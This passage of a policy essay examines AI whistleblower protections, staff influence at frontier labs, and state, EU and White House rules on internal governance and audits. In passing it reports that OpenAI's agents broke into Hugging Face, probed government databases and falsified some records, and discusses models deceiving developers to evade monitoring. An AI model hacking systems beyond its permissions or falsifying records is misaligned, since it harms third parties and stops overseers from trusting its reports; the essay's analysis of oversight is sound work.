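An employee who reports a danger often has to reveal a secret to explain it. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This would protect an engineer who showed the attorney general a confidential log as evidence that her company had broken SB 53. It offers much less protection to someone who reports a danger that may not break any law. California's general whistleblower law also has an exception that lets employers act against staff who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets.

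An employee takes a greater risk by giving confidential information to METR than by giving it to the government. Government evaluators, such as those at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, work for a federal authority. METR is a private organisation, so an employee who shares information with it depends mainly on her employer's permission. She could lose her job even if her report turns out to be right.

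This is odd, since the developers have invited METR in to find the same problems. A company could fix it by promising, in the assessor's contract, not to punish staff for good-faith answers within an agreed scope. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research instead limits which employees the assessors can talk to freely. According to The Hans India, Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". That seems likely after three dismissals and without a written promise.

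### The European Union and Congress

The European Union protects more people. Its general directive on whistleblowers, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, protects contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. Organisations with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. People can also report directly to the authorities, and the European AI Office has run an online tool for anonymous reports since November 2025.

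The EU whistleblower directive even protects someone who goes to the press if the authorities do not act in time, or if she reasonably believes the danger to the public is imminent. If she meets the directive's conditions, she can lawfully reveal a trade secret, and an employer who punishes her must prove that it had another reason. But her report must concern a breach of the law. It is also doubtful how much the directive would help an engineer who works for an American company in San Francisco, where most of OpenAI's research takes place.

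U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. They could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue in federal court, and companies could not use arbitration clauses to keep them out of court. Neither chamber of Congress appears to have passed the bill.

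The bill would cover reports to regulators, Congress and people inside the company. It would strengthen protection for staff outside California and for those who do not work on safety, but it would not clearly protect an employee who took a concern to METR.

### The disputes of 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over outside contacts before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three external researchers, and that OpenAI had been unhappy about a memo he sent directors on weak security. The company denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. The similarity to the 2026 cases makes a pattern plausible, but a company enforcing a strict confidentiality rule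 in good faith would produce the same pattern.

A month later, Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or risk losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had given up his equity so he could criticise OpenAI in future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company removed the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it.

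In June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They mainly asked that researchers be allowed to raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024).

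The letter set out four principles. Companies should not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks. They should create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and should support a culture of open criticism. They should also protect staff who make confidential information public after other channels have failed. No major developer is known to have accepted that last principle in full, which is understandable because an employee would decide for herself when the other channels had failed, and might be wrong. The anonymous route to an independent organisation is more practical, and would have given Korbak and Balesni a clearer place to take their concerns.

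In July 2024, other employees anonymously asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted staff from speaking about risks, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's NDAs*. Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman that the company's agreements might be stopping employees from making legally protected disclosures to regulators. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI followed such policies itself. Later that year, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns.

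### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including Wang, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It called for an international effort to slow development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could keep up.

Employees take less risk in signing a letter with a thousand names than one with three, because the company depends on them to build its models and cannot easily dismiss so many. American labour law also protects most employees who act together over their working conditions, although it probably covers a complaint about exit agreements better than one about the pace of AI development.

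The companies did not endorse the idea immediately. In late August METR reported on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The report alarmed Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, who resigned days later with a public warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance that their products would wipe out humanity. Dario Amodei then used the signatories' word in the title of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed with the idea the same day.

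The endorsements did not commit Anthropic or OpenAI to a slower schedule. The firm promise was to admit outside evaluators, which each company could do without waiting for an international agreement. The letter probably helped by giving executives a word for slowing down that sounded less drastic than "stop", and by showing them that many of their own staff wanted to slow down. But the attack, METR's report and Coxon's resignation also came before the pledges, so it is hard to know how much the letter added.

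### Decisions that staff changed

The clearest safety-related case of staff influence is OpenAI's 2024 reversal on exit agreements. After former employees objected publicly, OpenAI changed the agreements within days, and people who had been silent could speak. Staff also helped end Google's Project Maven contract in 2018 and bring Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. In all three cases, they had publicity or a credible threat to leave, and they did not rely on an internal hotline.

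Objections to particular launches and tests have been less successful. In 2024, OpenAI employees worried that the company was rushing GPT-4 Omni to meet a May release date, but management went ahead, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack also did not change the tests in time.

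It is too early to credit the three dismissed researchers with influencing any OpenAI decision. OpenAI signed contracts with outside assessors after the researchers' letter, but it was already finalising those contracts when it replied. Its agreement on monitorability will mean more if it turns down a more capable design because people could not read the model's reasoning.

No report through a formal channel is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a frontier model. Such cases may exist, because a channel that works well can resolve a concern before outsiders hear of it. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of reports from covered employees. The summaries will give the public a first indication of how often staff report to the state, but they won't show how many reports stay inside the companies or what directors do with them.

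Staff warnings can influence an outside authority after management has ignored them. In the complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General quotes current and former employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If the court orders OpenAI to change how it tests models, those employees will have helped bring about a change they could not get from their own executives.

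## What laws and the White House accord require of internal governance

Most of the new AI laws require a developer to describe how it governs itself, but let it decide who sits on each internal body and what that body can block. Only a few rules go further. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, and the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for an independent board committee at each company that signed it, but nobody can enforce the accord.

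| Instrument | Who it covers | Body or role it requires | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | None in particular | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | None in particular | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
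| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same companies | An outside auditor | Mostly January 2028 | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Under the code, board-level oversight and a separate risk officer | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Six signatories | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | September 2026 | None |

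### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework covering ten subjects. These include its "internal governance practices", how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and how it reviews the evidence before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these, so a company whose chief executive decides alone could probably comply by describing that arrangement.

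California's law also requires a company to follow the framework it publishes. A developer that ignored its own voluntary policy used to risk only bad publicity, but the state's attorney general can now sue it for a civil penalty. If a company's framework requires a safety officer to approve each release, and the chief executive launches a model without that approval, the company violates state law.

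This also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a framework as vague as xAI's would be hard to enforce in court. SB 53 also lets a company rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so Anthropic could drop another pledge and still comply.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. At Anthropic's offer price, $1 million is less than a millionth of the company's value, equivalent to a fine of about nine cents for a person with $100,000. If a court found that a company had broken its own safety rules, the damage to its reputation would probably hurt it much more than the fine.

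California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request, but they give the office regular information about models that only staff use, which voluntary frameworks often leave out. SB 53 doesn't give the office any power to act on a worrying summary.

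Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a company attacked by a model does not have to wait for the developer to report the attack.

It is uncertain whether the Hugging Face break-in met the definition. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the most relevant part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count, but OpenAI's agents had falsified some records and were being tested on hacking, not deception. Lawyers could still dispute how much the catastrophic risk had increased. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, so a developer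 with poor monitoring can report later.

SB 53's penalties are only monetary, whereas the attorney general, in a November complaint against OpenAI under other laws, asks a court to order changes. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the law against ten principles, including accountability and governance, and finds only partial or vague alignment. That seems fair if SB 53 is supposed to control risk by itself, but the law does better at making companies keep the promises they choose to make.

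### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the California, New York and Illinois laws are very similar except for Illinois's audit requirement. All three require a published framework, transparency reports, risk assessments and incident reports. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has happened. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has more practice questioning companies than an emergency office.

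The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could therefore have overruled a chief executive's judgement about a release. The ban was removed in negotiations between the governor and the legislature, and the final law mostly requires disclosure.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, most of whose duties begin on 1 January 2028. Developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts a year earlier or pay $1,000 a day, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's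 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that the company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the same documents, apparently with the redactions.

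An annual audit would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, a question its November contracts leave out. An Illinois auditor could ask whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed each launch that the framework says it should, but could not object that the group is too weak, because the law leaves the group's design to the company.

Ordinary citizens cannot enforce these laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits. In California, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties, but the law does not expressly bar private lawsuits. In IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, the lawyer Lily Li suggests that consumers could use a company's disclosures as evidence in lawsuits over deceptive practices. An advocacy group that finds a false claim in a company's framework therefore has somewhat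 better prospects in California.

### California's rules for auditors

California does not require AI developers to be audited, but on 9 September 2026 its governor signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors whom the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly does not require developers to hire one. A verifier may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

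SB 813 gives outsiders a part in writing the rules. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency's criteria could later become the standard for compulsory audits, so a safety researcher might have more influence in a working group than on any company's advisory council.

An earlier draft would have given developers a stronger reason to take part. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but does not settle the case, so fewer companies may volunteer. But the presumption would have made certification so valuable that developers would have had good reason to look for a lenient verifier.

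The companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state from 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Someone who had material responsibility for the subject at the company must wait 12 months before auditing it, a rule that would affect some of METR's hiring. Auditors must also report any important gaps in their access.

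AB 1405 applies only to audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that checks whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably need to register. METR's study of a training run probably would not count as a covered audit, and it is unclear whether Accenture's work would. If it did, Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would be hard to reconcile with the law's ban on business ties that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence.

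### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. It can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

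Of these instruments, only the code sets out in any detail who inside a company should be responsible for what. Its chapter on safety and security separates four tasks: overseeing the risk, owning it, monitoring it and checking that the process works. A company can meet this commitment by, for example, giving oversight to a board committee and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. An internal auditor can do the checking, much as Schuett proposed in 2023.

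Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but it must still comply with the AI Act and can propose another way to do so. Meta would have trouble with the code's rule on separate executives, because Alexandr Wang judges models that his own teams build. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, but it did not specify in its June 2026 framework who does any of the four tasks, though it may have told the Commission privately.

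The code also calls for independent outside evaluators before a release, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a company might also find nobody qualified because it offered poor terms. Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, and the public gets summaries at most.

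Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model directly or through independent experts. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

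The Commission does not appear to have publicly used any of these powers against a frontier developer in the first four months. It may be settling matters through informal requests, which the law encourages, or still hiring the people it needs.

### The White House accord

Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, a chip maker that also develops models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

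IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the four layers of the one-page accord. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator, and designates an independent board committee to read the reports and ensure that problems are fixed. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

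Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it has no legal effect because it includes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It also does not specify what the auditor must test. The board committee must oversee the process, but the accord does not give it the right to delay a model.

The accord continued a federal preference for voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary government review of certain models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). In August, the administration met the largest developers about rules for frontier models and kept the rulebook private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026), so outsiders can hardly influence it.

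AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, argues that the accord asks for nothing new because every signatory already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board-level oversight of AI. That is roughly true of OpenAI and Anthropic, but much less so of the others:

- **OpenAI** has since signed the four assessor agreements. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, while the accord refers to a committee of the company's own board.
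- **Anthropic** had a safety and risk committee of two outside directors, and has brought in METR and Accenture.
- **Google** has no publicly known independent board committee for frontier risks, since executives also sit on its AGI Futures Council.
- **Meta** has not named a committee for frontier risks, but could extend the remit of its privacy committee.
- **xAI** has no publicly known committee or auditor, and its parent, SpaceX, would presumably have to supply the directors.
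- **Nvidia** has not announced any of the new bodies, as far as is publicly known.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at the 3 December meeting each signatory agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will "aim" to have the board committee meet.

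These dates make the accord more useful than its critics expected, because anyone can check in February whether Alphabet has a committee and who is on it. If the accord leads Google to create a committee it would not otherwise have created, that would be a real change in governance, even without a law. But a company could also comply with the accord by appointing three busy directors who meet once a quarter and read what management sends them.

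### A regulator doubts a release

Suppose that in March 2028 a large American developer plans to release a model worldwide in two weeks. An employee tells a regulator that the model failed a test of whether it helps novices make pathogens, and that management decided to launch anyway. The regulator wants to see the test and, if the employee is right, stop the release.

| Regulator and instrument | Ask for the evidence | Inspect the model | Stop the release |
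|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, though mostly with its general investigative powers | No right under the law | Only through a court, under other laws |
| New York, RAISE Act | Receives the required reports | No clear right | Only through a court, under other laws |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Receives the audit report | Only the company's auditor does | Only through a court, under other laws |
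| European Commission, AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the EU |
| Federal officials, White House accord | Yes, but the company may refuse | Only by invitation | No |

California's attorney general would probably do best to call the company's lawyers. If the developer were OpenAI, he could also use the information rights in his 2025 agreement with the company. SB 53 would help him most after the launch, when he could compare the company's public summary with the failed test and sue if the summary was misleading. SB 813 and AB 1405 would not help, because nobody has to hire the auditors they regulate.

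Illinois would have an audit report only if the company had finished its first audit. The report would cover the company's past conduct, so an auditor who visited in January could not have seen a test from March.

The Commission has the strongest powers but would struggle to use them within two weeks, because it would have to request the documents, arrange an evaluation and establish a serious concern before it could restrict the model. Under the code, it may not receive the full model report until release, or sometimes a little later. It is more likely to act against a model that is already on sale. The developer could also launch everywhere except Europe.

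None of these instruments lets a regulator quickly stop a model worldwide before its release. The US Commerce Department's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 came closer, though it followed the launch. It showed that governments can act within days when they have a broad power and decide to use it. But a national security directive gives outsiders little chance to examine the evidence or object.

### Inquiries after the 2026 incidents

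The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to AI Central, it is looking at how they contained their agents and what they disclosed about the incidents. It plans to send civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, and to compel testimony from METR and from executives at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The FTC can go to court if a company refuses to answer its questions. It cannot halt a model on its own authority, but it can ask a judge for an order or negotiate a settlement. Its 2019 settlement required Meta to set up its independent privacy committee. That is a deeper change to a company's governance than SB 53 or the RAISE Act requires, and an investigation of the AI laboratories could end in a similar settlement.

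The demand on METR could lead developers to show assessors less. They gave METR confidential material on the understanding that it would control who saw it, but they may now expect the government to obtain whatever an assessor learns. The FTC could reduce this risk by asking the companies for the original records first.

Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Companies do not have to answer a senator's letter. A Senate committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, but it cannot fine a company for a weak safety process or delay its models.

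Australia's parliament has also opened an inquiry. OpenAI's agents had probed government databases, including that of Australia's national healthcare system, according to AI Central. Australian parliamentary committees can summon people and documents within the country, such as a local manager, but would have great difficulty compelling an engineer in San Francisco to appear. Public hearings may still bring out facts that the company has not volunteered, as Musk's trial did.

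### Should audits be compulsory?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide the best argument for compulsory audits. Both depend heavily on what a company publishes about itself, and a state attorney general has no routine way to check it. An employee who reports a breach risks her career. An auditor who reads the records every year makes the duty to follow a framework much easier to enforce. Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a possible next phase of regulation, in which third parties verify what companies disclose.

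Requiring audits by law would also make auditors less dependent on a developer's goodwill. Under the Illinois law, a developer can replace an auditor that criticizes it, but it has to hire another, and a sudden change would attract attention.

Opponents argue that AI auditing lacks objective standards. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature" for this reason and warned that a registry without such standards would encourage poor audits and breed distrust. Qualified assessors are also scarce. If every large developer needs an auditor by 2028, some of the work may go to compliance firms that know little about how a model can deceive its monitors.

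This objection applies more to judging whether a model is safe than to checking how a company behaved. A competent auditor does not need new science to establish whether a review group met before a launch, whether it saw the failed tests and who overruled it. Anthropic's yearly procedural review already does something similar. Illinois has also given developers and auditors more than a year to prepare.

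Audits could also protect large companies from smaller competitors. AI Central argues that only established developers can absorb the cost, and reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sees the laboratories' safety campaign similarly. The Illinois rule largely avoids this problem by exempting companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less. The objection would become serious if a later law required the same audits of start-ups.

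False reassurance seems a greater danger. A company could pass every audit by following a framework that allows reckless releases, and its customers might take the results as proof that its model is safe. Auditors should therefore have to explain prominently what they did not assess, as AB 1405 requires in their reports to the company.

Compulsory process audits are probably worth having despite these problems, but the developer should not choose the auditor alone. The accord's board committees could approve the choice, as Anthropic's trust does for reviewers of Risk Reports. Or a state could choose the auditor and have the company pay, much as California can already do with experts for major OpenAI transactions.
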